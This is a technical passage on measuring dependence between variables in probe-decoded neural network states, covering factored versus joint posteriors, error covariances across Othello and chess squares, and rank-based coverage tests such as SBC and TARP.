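The data the network receives can determine whether the posterior has dependence. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied simulated agents, small automata with memory that take one another's actions as inputs. They proved that if two agents start independent and the sequence records every action, the posterior over their internal states remains a product. They then trained transformers on such records. In a ring of N agents that each pass their action to the next, the factored representation has 8N dimensions and the joint one has 9^N − 1, or 40 and 59,048 for five agents. For rings of three, four and five agents, the trained networks matched the factored prediction to within one dimension at the 95% threshold, where the joint representation would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions.

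In another experiment with two agents, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions. An unexpected action by the visible agent may then come from its own memory or from an input that the record omits, so inferences about one agent's memory depend on the state of the other. The exact posterior varied in 8 dimensions when all actions were visible and in about 22 when one agent's were hidden. The trained networks used an average of 16 dimensions with all actions visible and 27 with one agent's hidden, and the number was higher in all ten comparisons. The networks evidently responded to the dependence, but they used twice the exact number of dimensions when all actions were visible, so a count of dimensions gives only a rough idea of how much dependence a network has kept.

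Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the networks used the information that probes could read. They replaced the part of the activations that encoded one agent's posterior with its counterpart from another sequence, then compared the network's next prediction with the Bayes' rule prediction for the altered combination. For the main pair of agents, the replacement closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and the exact effect given by Bayes' rule. The replacement worked less well for some other pairs.

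Probe accuracy alone would have been weaker evidence. When the two agents changed places, linear probes on an untrained network explained at least 83% of the variance in each agent's posterior, compared with at least 99.8% after training. The sequences had only eight tokens, and even random weights can preserve much of the information in such a short input. An untrained network is therefore a useful control for any decoder.

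### Variables with a common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, used a smaller process whose dependence is simple enough to work out by hand. A parent variable is + or − with equal probability, and each of its two children independently copies it with probability p. The network reads one symbol for each variable in random order, so the parent may come last, in which case the network must infer it from the children. They used three contexts with separate alphabets and set p to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

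Suppose p is 0.9 and the network has read one child, whose value is +. The exact posterior over the two variables still to come, the parent and the other child, assigns probability 0.81 to both being +, 0.09 to a + parent with a − child, 0.01 to a − parent with a + child, and 0.09 to both being −. Their total correlation is 0.21 bits.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. In one context per network, they excluded the parent from training whenever it followed both children, so the network had to apply what it had learned in the other contexts. By Bayes' rule, each child raises or lowers the log-odds that the parent is + by log[p/(1 − p)], so two children that agree should produce twice the shift of one. In the excluded cases, the networks' log-odds shifted in the right direction but by less than this.

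The researchers then changed the activations along a direction that encodes what the network has inferred about the parent. If the parent's probability changes, Bayes' rule fixes the new probability for the unseen child:

2 × P(child is +) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2 × P(parent is +) − 1)

The two predictions moved together approximately as this equation requires, with the closest match at p = 0.9. A single internal quantity therefore drives both marginals, which a probe for either variable alone could not have shown. Agreement with the equation does not show whether the network represents the joint distribution correctly, because the equation only relates one marginal to the other.

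When Mohammadpour and Franke reversed the value of a parent that the network had already read, its prediction for the remaining child changed by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60. These figures suggest that multiplying the network's prediction for the parent by its prediction for the child once the parent is known would give a nearly correct joint distribution. However, the network computes the prediction for the child after reading the parent, so a decoder of the earlier activations has no access to that computation.

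### A minimal test case

A good minimal test needs a parameter that raises the total correlation from zero without changing the marginals. The copying probability p in the common-cause process is suitable, since the children are independent at p = 0.5 and identical at p = 1. Random tokens like those Shai and colleagues used do not provide such a parameter. If a single token encodes two fair bits and is random with probability ε, the total correlation given the token peaks at only about 0.09 bits, near ε = 0.3, and returns to zero at ε = 1.

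This proposed design is based on that process, and all its figures are calculated. Four two-valued variables, S_1 to S_4, each copy a hidden fair coin with probability p. The input starts with a token that gives p, followed by noisy readings such as "S_2 is 1", each correct with probability 0.8. The network learns to predict the next reading. There are only 16 states, and each state's exact posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by 0.8 for every reading that agrees with it and by 0.2 for every one that does not.

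When an input has as many readings of 1 as of 0 for each variable, the readings cancel out and the posterior equals the prior. Every marginal is then 0.5, whatever the value of p:

| Copying probability p | Total correlation (bits) | Correct probability that all four are equal | Product decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.248 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.411 | 0.125 |
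| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.656 | 0.125 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 1 | 0.125 |

The value of p has to vary between inputs. If it were always 0.9, a structured decoder could learn the dependence from its training labels without using the activations. Varying p also means that encoding it helps the network with the prediction task. After a single reading of "S_1 is 1", the next reading of S_2 will be 1 with probability 0.62 if p is 0.9, but 0.5 if p is 0.5.

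Suppose half of the inputs have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.9. On inputs whose readings cancel, the exact posterior has an average joint log loss of 3.40 bits. If the activations no longer encode p, the best possible decoder averages the two posteriors and has a loss of 3.66 bits. The product decoder has a loss of 4.00 bits even with exact marginals. A structured decoder with a loss well below 3.66 bits must therefore have read something about the dependence from the network.

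A researcher can scale the same test up to 64 variables, as many as an Othello board has squares. Once the value of the coin is known, the variables are independent, so the exact posterior is a weighted average of two products, one for each side of the coin. The time needed to calculate the probability of any one state therefore grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

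## Measuring whether errors on different squares occur together

Most probed networks have no exact posterior to compare with, but the probe's outputs and the true boards for a set of held-out games are enough to test whether errors on different squares occur together. This test should come before building a structured decoder, because errors can occur together for a reason that better marginals would remove.

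### Counting the wrong squares

For each held-out position, take the label with the highest probability on every square, and record E_i = 1 if the label for square i is wrong and E_i = 0 if it is right. Ten thousand positions give a table with 10,000 rows and 64 columns. The average of column i is the square's error rate, e_i, and the covariance of two columns is

Cov(E_i, E_j) = (share of positions in which both squares are wrong) − e_i × e_j

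These values form a 64×64 matrix with the variances e_i × (1 − e_i) on its diagonal. As with the piece counts, the entries of the matrix add up to the variance of N, the number of wrong squares per board.

Single entries of the matrix are usually too noisy to use. If two squares are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in about one of the 10,000 positions. If they are wrong together twice as often, their correlation is only 0.01, and the researcher sees about two such positions. Summing all 4,032 off-diagonal entries makes dependence of this size detectable.

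It also helps to sum the covariances within separate groups of pairs, since positive covariances between some squares can cancel negative ones between others. In Othello, one natural group is pairs of squares that share a row, column or diagonal, because discs flip along these lines. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, count an average of 2.2 flipped discs per move in random games. A probe that misses the flips of one move therefore gets about two squares on one line wrong at once. They also trained networks on a variant with only 0.27 flips per move, so comparing the error covariances in the two games would test whether missed flips explain why errors occur together.

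Covariances describe only pairs of squares, so the researcher should also compare the whole distribution of N with what independent errors would give. Suppose that three squares are each wrong half the time and that the number of errors is always even. Errors on any two squares are then independent, so every covariance is zero, but all three squares are right in a quarter of positions instead of the eighth expected if all three errors were independent.

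To calculate the distribution for independent errors, start with a probability of 1 for zero errors and add the squares one at a time:

new P(k errors) = old P(k errors) × (1 − e_i) + old P(k − 1 errors) × e_i

When computed from the overall error rates e_i, this baseline shows whether errors occur together for any reason. To test the product decoder itself, we can replace e_i in each position with the probe's error probability for that square, which is 1 minus its highest probability there, and average the resulting distributions over positions. This average is the distribution of N that the product decoder predicts, so any difference from the observed counts is an error in the decoder's whole-board probabilities.

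### Resampling whole games

Consecutive positions in a game share most of their pieces, so an error often persists for many moves. A confidence interval that treats positions as independent is therefore much too narrow. The remedy is to draw complete games at random with replacement, keep all the positions from each game drawn, and recalculate the covariances and the distribution of N. After many repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each recalculated value give its 95% interval.

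*Chess-World-Model* computes its intervals in this way, from 10,000 resamples of 10,000 games. Its largest transformer predicted the complete state correctly in 72.93% of 3.29 million positions from random games, with an interval of 72.59% to 73.26%. This interval is seven times as wide as it would be if the positions were independent, so the 3.29 million positions give about the same precision as 68,000 independent ones.

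In the benchmark's shorter random games, the same transformer's mistakes clustered strongly in particular games. It was right in 97.38% of positions, and a game had 70 positions on average. If mistakes were independent, a 70-position game would have a 16% chance of containing none, but 76.62% of games contained none.

These intervals cover only the choice of test games. Repeating the training with different random seeds could change the results further.

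### Shared difficulty and dependence given the activations

Errors can occur together because the squares depend on one another given the activations, or because some positions are harder to decode than others. The law of total covariance separates the two. Let e_i(h) be the probability that the probe's answer for square i is wrong when the activations are h. Then

Cov(E_i, E_j) = average over h of Cov(E_i, E_j | h) + Cov(e_i(h), e_j(h))

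The average before the plus sign measures how much the errors on the two squares depend on each other given the activations. The covariance after it measures shared difficulty, and is positive when the same board positions raise the error probabilities of both squares.

Shared difficulty harms the product decoder only if the probe fails to report it. Let q be the complete set of probabilities that the probe outputs for a position, and let e_i(q) be the average of e_i(h) over all positions with that output. Applying the same law again gives

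Cov(e_i(h), e_j(h)) = average over q of Cov(e_i(h), e_j(h) | q) + Cov(e_i(q), e_j(q))

The last covariance measures the variation in difficulty that shows in the probe's output. If the probe outputs an error probability of e_i(q) for each square i, the product decoder already lowers its whole-board probability on hard positions. The average over q measures the remaining variation in difficulty, among positions that receive the same output.

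In this example, worked out by hand, the probe's probabilities don't reflect how difficult a board is, and its errors on different squares are independent given the activations. Half of all boards are easy, and the probe makes no errors on them. On the other half, it gets each square wrong 2% of the time, independently of the other squares. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to its preferred label on every square of every board. Its preferred label for each square is wrong on 1% of boards overall, so the stated probability is calibrated.

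| Wrong squares on the board | Product decoder expects | True share of boards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% | 63.7% |
| 1 | 34.0% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 11.5% |
| 3 or more | 2.7% | 6.8% |

The true share of perfect boards is 63.7%, the average of 100% for the easy boards and 0.98^64 = 27.4% for the hard ones. The true distribution and the product decoder's distribution both have a mean of 0.64 wrong squares per board. The variance of this count is 64 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.63 under the product decoder, but the true variance is 1.04.

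The difference of 0.40 is the sum of the 4,032 off-diagonal covariances, each 0.0001. The correlation between any two squares is therefore 0.01, as in the earlier example of a pair too weakly related to detect. With 10,000 independent positions, the variance of the count has a standard error of about 0.02, so an excess of 0.40 would be easy to detect.

A probe that distinguished easy boards from hard ones would fix the miscalibration without a structured decoder. It would assign each square's prediction a probability of 1 on easy boards and 0.98 on hard ones. The product over all squares would be 1 for an easy board and 0.274 for a hard one, which are the correct probabilities that the whole board is decoded without error.

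A structured decoder that could not tell the boards apart could also learn to give the preferred board 63.7%. Counting only whether each square is right or wrong, it would lower the average joint log loss by 0.12 bits per board, compared with 0.64 bits for the better probe. Even the better probe's gain is only 0.01 bits per square, so a comparison of average log losses for single squares could easily miss it.

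With real data, the researcher can measure what the probe's output leaves unexplained. Let r_i be the error probability that the probe states for square i in a given position. If the stated probabilities are right and the errors are independent once the output is known, the variance of

(E_1 − r_1) + … + (E_64 − r_64)

equals the average over positions of the sum of r_i × (1 − r_i). Any excess is the sum, over all pairs of different squares, of the dependence given the activations and the unreported difficulty. In the worked case, the original probe has a variance of 1.04 against an expected 0.63. For the improved probe both numbers are 0.63.

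To find out which of the two is causing an excess, the researcher can train another model on separate games to predict from the activations which squares the probe will get wrong. If the excess disappears when this model's predictions replace the r_i, it came from difficulty that the probe's probabilities did not reflect, and the marginals need improving. If the excess remains, it may come from dependence given the activations or from difficulty that the new model failed to predict.

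The division also depends on how much information a decoder can extract. Othello-GPT's complete activations almost certainly determine the board, so a decoder that could use all the information in them would leave no dependence between squares. Practical decoders extract less, and a structured decoder is useful for modeling the dependence that remains.

### Results for chess and Othello

Papers on board probes mostly report averages over squares. The accuracies quoted earlier for Othello-GPT are such averages, as is the 99.6% for chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona report a skill score of 0.975 for their linear probe on ordinary Othello, meaning the probe makes 2.5% as many errors as always choosing each square's most common label.

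*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a decoder's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. A linear probe scored 0.99, or 0.98 excluding blank squares and the initial board state. These scores don't measure how often the probe gets a whole board right. Published whole-board accuracies for probes on frozen activations are hard to find, although researchers could calculate them from the same outputs.

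Balogh and Jelasity (2026) describe a pattern in the errors of chess probes in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each on chess games and fitted linear probes to the final layer. For a network trained on 16 million human games, a probe fitted after training was right on 96.98% of all squares, but on 91.82% of the squares that held a piece or that the probe predicted held one.

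Balogh and Jelasity found that the probes are biased towards predicting "empty" and identify pieces less accurately as a game goes on. Average accuracy over all squares stays high because late positions have many empty squares, which the probes classify correctly. Giving occupied squares 2 to 20 times the weight in training improved accuracy on pieces only slightly.

Late positions are therefore harder for many squares at once. This shared difficulty can make a product decoder miscalibrated, depending on whether the probes' confidence on pieces also falls late in the game, which cannot be determined from accuracies alone.

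The closest available whole-board rates come from *Chess-World-Model*. Its networks have a separate classifier for each of the 75 labels and are trained to reduce the sum of the classifiers' log losses, which makes them product decoders. However, they are not probes on frozen activations, because the classifiers and the network train together. In random games, the largest network of each of four designs got all 64 squares right in 81.25%, 84.97%, 87.44% and 92.08% of positions.

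These networks' errors occur together. Seven of the labels record whose turn it is and which special moves remain possible. For the largest transformer, at least one of the seven was wrong in 2.47% of positions. About 94% of those positions also had a wrong square, as calculated from the published rates. If the two kinds of error were independent, the figure would be 18.75%, the share of all positions with a wrong square.

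Much of this dependence comes from the length of the games. The table compares the same transformer's accuracy on complete states with the accuracy calculated for 75 independent labels with equal error rates. A ply is a move by one player.

| Position in the game | Single labels right | Complete state right, if independent | Complete state right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 plies | 99.85% | 89.4% | 89.8% |
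| 160–180 plies | 99.68% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 240–260 plies | 99.56% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 320–340 plies | 98.69% | 37.2% | 37.6% |
| All positions | 99.33% | 60.4% | 72.9% |

The measured value is 12.5 points above the calculated one over all positions, but at most 1.4 points above it within each of the four ranges. Pooling short and long games therefore creates most of the apparent dependence, as in the worked case with easy and hard boards. A researcher who uses a single covariance matrix for all positions should calculate a separate one for each stage of the game.

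For a given average error rate, independent labels are most likely to all be correct when their error rates are equal. A measured value above the calculated one is therefore evidence that errors occur together, but a lower one doesn't show whether they are independent. Between 400 and 420 plies, the calculated value is 4.8% and the measured value is 0.04%. Independent errors could produce this gap if a few labels are nearly always wrong. Because error rates may differ between labels, the errors within each range may also be more dependent than the table suggests. Knowing each label's error rate would settle the question.

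### Complete grids predicted by language models

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of accuracy for six large language models. Each model received a starting grid, written rules and a list of events, such as moving objects or recolouring a region, and had to write out the final grid. The grids had 252 or 256 cells in two, three or four dimensions, and a simulator supplied the correct answer. Grid-Bench tests the models' written answers, not states decoded from their activations, but the answers show how errors can be distributed over a large state.

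Complete-grid accuracy fell sharply as the number of events increased. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 95% of grids entirely right after one event and 13% after 64. After 64 events, an average of 81.6% of the cells in its valid answers were right. If each cell had independently had an 18.4% chance of being wrong, the probability of a perfect grid would have been below 10^−20. The perfect grids raise the average, and about a fifth of the cells in the imperfect grids were wrong.

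Differences in difficulty explain at least part of this clustering. Across the tests with 8 to 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79 of 96 tasks in which an event relabels a connected region, but only 17 of 96 in which a region grows or shrinks by one layer. After 16 events, it solved 49 of 64 tasks in two dimensions and 17 of 64 in four. An early mistake can also spread, because each event acts on the grid produced by earlier events.

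Complete-state accuracy can also hide differences in how many cells are wrong. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar complete-grid accuracy after eight events. But on the 84 tasks where both gave a valid but wrong grid, the median number of wrong cells was 14 for Kimi K2.5 and 67 for MiniMax M2.5. A decoder's distribution of N shows how often it makes no errors and how many it makes otherwise.

The two published scores also cover different sets of answers, because an invalid answer counts as wrong for complete-grid accuracy but is excluded from cell accuracy. After 64 events, Claude 5 Sonnet had the highest cell accuracy, 90.5%, but gave a valid grid for only 58 of 192 tasks. Comparing whole-board and per-square results requires calculating both from the same positions. Xu and colleagues resampled whole sequences of events for their confidence intervals because the tests at different lengths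 share a starting grid and early events.

### Estimating dependence from the marginals

Computing error covariances requires the true boards. Without them, a researcher could still try to use the marginals to identify positions with strongly dependent squares. Asadov and colleagues tested this approach on masked diffusion language models, which fill in missing words. They measured dependence within each model's own distribution, so their results do not show whether that distribution is correct.

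A single run of such a model gives the marginal distribution for every missing word, but the joint entropy of the words is harder to obtain. Asadov and colleagues estimated it by filling in the words one at a time in random order. At each step they recorded the entropy of the next word's distribution and then drew a word from it. They added up the recorded entropies and averaged the totals over 64 random orders. Subtracting this average from the sum of the marginal entropies gives the total correlation. On synthetic tasks with known answers, the method was accurate to within 0.0087 bits.

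They applied it to blocks of four adjacent tokens in encyclopedia articles and Python programs, using two versions each of the models Dream and LLaDA. For three of the four models, the best of 40 predictors based on the marginals explained 75% to 90% of the variation in total correlation. Its typical error was about one bit. Always guessing half of the maximum total correlation that the marginals allow gave an error 1.8 to 3.7 times as large. Most of the best predictor's accuracy came from that maximum. For LLaDA's base model, multiplying the maximum by a fixed fraction worked as well as the best predictor.

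With blocks of eight tokens, the error on the two base models rose to between 1.60 and 2.59 bits. A board can have many more than eight uncertain squares, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on boards.

Asadov and colleagues also compared simple rules for ranking blocks by how dependent their tokens are on each other. In all 24 comparisons, rules that averaged or summed over the whole block did better than rules that used only its least certain token. The sum of the squares' entropies is therefore a reasonable first guide to which boards need a structured decoder, although it can be high even when the squares are independent.

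In their tests on 355 sets of tokens from artificial tasks, the gap between the two highest probabilities ranked dependence much better than the highest probability alone, with a rank correlation of −0.60 compared with −0.20. This advantage disappeared on real text, so a shortcut for detecting dependence that works in a small designed process may also fail on a network trained on ordinary data.

The fourth model, the version of Dream trained to follow instructions, was an exception. Its predictions for a word depended strongly on the order in which the other words appeared, so they did not fit together into one joint distribution. On ordinary prose, its estimated total correlation was 4.4 to 5.6 bits below the actual loss from filling in the words independently, compared with a gap of about 0.4 to 1.1 bits for the base models. Anyone who builds a joint distribution for a board by predicting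 squares one after another should therefore check that different orders give similar probabilities for the same board.

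## Testing whether whole-board probabilities have the coverage they claim

Counting wrong squares uses only the decoder's preferred label for each square. The decoder also assigns a probability to every other board, and held-out positions can test those probabilities too. If each position has a set of boards with a total probability of 0.9, these sets should contain the true board in about nine positions out of ten. Coverage is the fraction of positions in which they do.

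The reliability table for single squares doesn't work well for complete boards. It groups cases by their stated probability, but when many squares are uncertain, every board has a probability close to zero. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) gives this reason for measuring calibration on individual tokens of its output sequences. The ranking tests below assess the complete board by reducing it to one number.

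### Ranking the true board among samples

For each held-out position with a known board, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the activations h and draw M complete boards from the decoder's distribution q(s | h).
2. Calculate a chosen number, T, for each sampled board and for the true board.
3. Count the samples whose T is lower than the true board's (call this count L) and the samples whose T is equal to it (call this count E).
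4. Draw a whole number K between 0 and E, all equally likely, and record the rank L + K.

If q(s | h) equals the correct distribution p(S | h), the true board and the samples are M + 1 draws from the same distribution. The true board is then equally likely to have any rank from 0 to M, and a histogram of the ranks over many positions should be flat. A peak in the middle means the decoder's distribution of T is too wide, and peaks at both ends mean it is too narrow. A slope means T tends to be too high or too low in the decoder's samples.

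Three published tests use this procedure with different choices of T:

- The highest-probability test uses the decoder's own probability for the board, q(s | h).
- Simulation-based calibration (SBC) uses a test quantity, such as the number of discs.
- TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points) uses the distance from a reference board, which for boards can be the number of squares on which the two differ.

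Ties are common on boards, so step 4 is essential. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) added random tie-breaking to SBC because the earlier version did not work for discrete variables. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduced TARP for continuous quantities. Its algorithm counts only samples strictly closer to the reference than the true value is, which can make a perfect decoder fail on boards. In the two-cell minefield, the exact posterior gives 0.5 to each of the two boards with one mine. Both boards differ from the reference "mine, mine" in one cell, so no sample is strictly closer than the true board, and every rank would be 0 without tie-breaking.

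### Highest-probability sets of boards

A highest-probability set contains the most probable boards, added in descending order of probability until their total reaches the chosen level. Large boards don't require a full list, because the true board is in the 90% set when its probability ranks in the top 90% of the samples.

The earlier example of easy and hard boards shows what the test can find. The probe gave its preferred label 0.99 on every square, although it made errors only on the hard half of the boards. Suppose that it splits the remaining 0.01 equally between the other two labels. The calculated coverage is:

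| Boards in the set | Number of boards | Stated probability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred board | 1 | 52.6% | 63.7% |
| Also those that differ from it on one square | 129 | 86.5% | 81.6% |
| Also those that differ from it on two squares | 8,193 | 97.3% | 93.2% |

The smallest set contains the true board more often than stated, and the larger sets contain it less often. Ruling out every board outside the largest set would rule out the true one in 6.8% of positions instead of the stated 2.7%.

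The test can miss errors because it treats boards with the same stated probability as interchangeable, even when their true probabilities differ. Lemos and colleagues built a biased estimator that showed correct coverage at every level on the continuous version of this test, but TARP detected the bias.

### Test quantities that combine several variables

One case study by Modrák and colleagues is a continuous version of the product decoder with exact marginals. They drew two unknown numbers from a normal distribution with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and generated three noisy observations of the pair. In the exact posterior, each number has a variance of 0.25 and the correlation is still 0.8. They replaced this posterior with two independent normal distributions with the correct means and variances.

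SBC found no problem when it ranked either number alone. Ranking their sum, difference or product revealed the error fairly quickly. The joint likelihood, which is the probability of all the observations given the two numbers, showed a serious discrepancy first.

The variances explain the results for the sum and the difference. The independent version gives both a variance of 0.5, but the correct variance is 0.9 for the sum and 0.1 for the difference. These variances imply that the independent version's intervals, which should contain the true value half of the time, contain the true sum 38% of the time and the true difference 87% of the time.

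Weather forecasters use nearly the same test, with the members of a forecast ensemble as the samples. They call the function that computes T a *pre-rank function*. *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) proposed two for forecasts with many variables. One averages the ranks of the separate variables, and the other measures how central a forecast is within the ensemble. Both detected several kinds of miscalibration in simulations and in temperature forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport.

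Laajil and colleagues list pre-rank functions based on the mean of the variables, their spread, the differences between neighbouring variables, and the predicted density. Comparable quantities for a board are the number of discs, the number of pairs of neighbouring squares with different labels, and the decoder's probability for the board. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) advises forecasters to choose pre-rank functions according to what they want to learn.

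Laajil and colleagues also propose a pre-rank that projects the outcome onto the directions in which the forecast varies most. This would be a poor choice for a product decoder. For squares with two labels, the decoder's covariance matrix is diagonal, so its main directions are single squares unless some squares have equal variances. The test would therefore mostly repeat the checks on single squares.

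A decoder that passes a test on one rare event may still represent dependence badly, because some test quantities hardly respond to dependence. In *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, Yi and Seo (2026) removed the correlations from forecasts of five weather variables and left the marginals unchanged. The predicted standard deviation of the difference between two air pressures grew 9-fold for forecasts one hour ahead and 32-fold for those 48 hours ahead. But the error score for a rare combination of hot and dry weather changed by no more than 4.2%, and it improved slightly at most forecast times.

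### The tests applied to two cells and one mine

In the minefield with exactly one mine, the product decoder gives each of the four boards a probability of 0.25. The table shows the calculated share of true boards that fall in each quarter of the ranks when the decoder supplies many samples. A decoder passes if each quarter holds 25% of the true boards.

| Number that is ranked | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
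|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder's probability for the board | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Whether cell 1 holds a mine | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Number of mines | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Whether there is exactly one mine | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Distance from "mine, clear" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Distance from "mine, mine" | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Distance from a reference drawn uniformly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

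The highest-probability test passes because every sample ties with the true board. Step 4 then draws the rank from all possible values, whichever board is true, so the test would pass even if the mine were in cell 1 every time.

For cell 1 alone, half of the samples have a mine. The true cell's rank falls in the lower half if it is clear, because it ties with the clear samples, and in the upper half if it holds a mine. Each case occurs in half of the fields, so the histogram is flat.

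The true number of mines is always one. A quarter of the samples have no mine and rank below it, half have one mine and tie with it, and a quarter have two and rank above it. Random tie-breaking spreads the ranks evenly over the middle half, which shows that the decoder's distribution of counts is too wide. With few samples, the concentration in the middle is weaker but still visible. For example, with three samples per field, the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3 occur in 15.6%, 34.4%, 34.4% and 15.6% of fields.

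If T is 1 for boards with exactly one mine and 0 for all others, the true board always scores 1 and half of the samples score 0, so its rank is always in the upper half. The same test works for any game with a legality check, because the true board is always legal.

For TARP with the reference "mine, clear", a quarter of the samples are at distance 0, half at distance 1 and a quarter at distance 2. The true board is either the reference, at distance 0, or the opposite board, at distance 2, so its rank is always in the lowest or highest quarter. With the reference "mine, mine" or "clear, clear", the samples' distances have the same distribution, but the true board is always at distance 1, so its rank is in the middle half.

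A uniformly drawn reference has one mine half the time and zero or two mines the other half. Pooling the ranks averages the patterns from these two cases into a flat histogram, regardless of the number of samples. Using a single reference, or plotting the ranks separately for each reference, reveals the error.

The joint likelihood, which worked well for Modrák and colleagues, fails to detect this error if the one-mine rule is part of the prior and there is no other evidence. The likelihood is then the same for every board, so all the samples tie. The board's prior probability reveals the error because it is 0.5 for boards with one mine and 0 for all others. In another example from Modrák and colleagues, a mistake in deriving a formula had distorted the prior. The prior density revealed that mistake quickly, well before the likelihood did.

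Counts can also reveal weak dependence spread over a large field. The earlier field has exactly 10 mines among its 64 cells, so the true count always ties with the samples that have 10 mines. All the true count's ranks therefore fall in a band that should hold only 13.6% of them.

### What the TARP theorem requires of the references

Lemos and colleagues proved that an estimated posterior is correct if its TARP coverage is right at every probability level and for every rule that chooses references, including rules that depend on the input. The proof assumes that the estimated and correct densities are both continuous and that the estimate is positive wherever the correct posterior is. Passing TARP with one set of random references does not meet these conditions.

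The theorem does not apply directly to boards because they are discrete, but a short argument gives a similar result. It assumes that the decoder gives every board a positive probability, that it supplies many samples, and that ties are broken at random. The lowest ranks then occur when the true board is the reference, r. This board makes up a share q(r | h) of the samples but is the true board with probability p(r | h), so the lowest ranks occur p(r | h) / q(r | h) times as often as they should.

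The reference for each h can be the board with the largest value of this ratio. Both distributions add up to 1, so whenever they differ, the largest ratio is above 1 and this reference makes the lowest ranks too common. Only a correct decoder can therefore pass for every rule. In the minefield, the largest ratio is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, so the reference "mine, clear" puts 50% of the ranks in the lowest quarter.

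Researchers can't use this rule without knowing p, but they can use several references that depend on the activations. A natural one is the board made from each separate probe's most probable label. Its distance from the true board is N, the number of wrong squares defined in the previous section. For each position, TARP compares N with the distances from this reference to the sampled boards.

In their experiments with normal distributions, Lemos and colleagues reached the same verdicts with uniform, normal and fixed references. This does not always hold for boards, because in the minefield the choice of reference determines whether the product decoder passes.

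### A decoder that ignores the activations

A decoder could ignore its input and always return the prior, the frequencies of complete boards across all games. This distribution contains no information about any particular position, but it is jointly calibrated, like the base-rate forecaster for a single square. The decoder passes the highest-probability test, SBC with any quantity calculated from the board alone, and TARP with references chosen independently of the input, because the true boards and its samples come from the same distribution.

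Lemos and colleagues demonstrated this with an estimator that received 50 fairly precise measurements of an unknown number but always returned the prior. In 500 simulations, the estimator had correct coverage under the highest-density test and under TARP with independent references. TARP detected the problem when they placed each reference near the first measurement. *Learning Gaia* (2026), which trains a generative model on a catalogue of stars, acknowledges that its version of TARP has the same limitation.

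The solution for SBC is to use a test quantity that depends on the input as well as the board. Suppose the clue in the earlier minefield example is "exactly one mine" in half of the fields and "none or two" in the other half. The product decoder gives every board a probability of 0.25, which is now also the prior. Even the number of mines, which depends only on the board, passes the test because its ranks are in the middle half under one clue and in the outer quarters under the other.

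Let T be 1 if the board agrees with the clue and 0 otherwise. The true board always scores 1 and half of the samples score 0, so every rank is in the upper half and the decoder fails the test. T is the probability of the clue given the board, which is the joint likelihood here. TARP also detects the problem if the reference is "mine, mine" under the clue "exactly one mine" and "mine, clear" under the other clue, because the true board is then always at distance 1 from the reference.

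Modrák and colleagues tested a posterior that ignored all the data and equalled the prior. Using quantities based on the likelihood, they detected the error after a handful of simulations. Smaller omissions were harder to detect. When the posterior ignored one of three observations, detecting the error with the joint likelihood took about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, although testing the likelihood of the missing observation alone exposed the error fairly quickly. For a board decoder that may neglect certain moves, a test quantity that involves those moves is therefore more useful than one that covers the whole game.

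A quantity calculated from the activations tests the decoder against p(S | h), while one calculated from the input tests it against p(S | input), a stricter standard. Failure on the stricter test can come from the network as well as from the decoder.

Modrák and colleagues prove that when the exact posterior is available, the ratio of that posterior to the decoder's probability, p(s | input) / q(s | h), is in principle the only quantity SBC needs to check. The decoder passes only if the two distributions agree, except in cases with probability zero. The small processes with known rules are therefore useful for SBC as well as for comparing losses.

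### Coverage on average and in particular positions

The tests average over all held-out positions, so errors in different kinds of position can cancel. In *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) examined this problem with neural networks that estimate a property of the early universe from simulated maps of matter. The networks' estimates passed both SBC and TARP. They then held the true value fixed and compared the estimates with those from a conventional likelihood analysis, using 1,000 test simulations. When the networks combined two summaries of the map, their posteriors were often too wide, and sometimes less precise than with either summary alone.

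However, even an exact posterior can have poor coverage when results are grouped by the true state. Suppose board A has a probability of 99%, board B has 1%, and the evidence cannot distinguish them. The set containing only A has the stated 99% coverage overall, but 0% coverage among positions where B is the true board, although the decoder has made no error.

Grouping positions by what the decoder can read gives a fairer test. Modrák and colleagues prove that a correct posterior has uniform ranks within every subset of possible inputs, and that if the distribution of the test quantity is wrong, the ranks must be non-uniform in at least one subset. For Othello or chess, it would be sensible to plot ranks separately for early, middle and late positions. Each group needs enough games, since splitting the data makes every test noisier. Reversing the sign of T in some of the groups would instead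 keep all the data in one test and make errors that previously cancelled add up.

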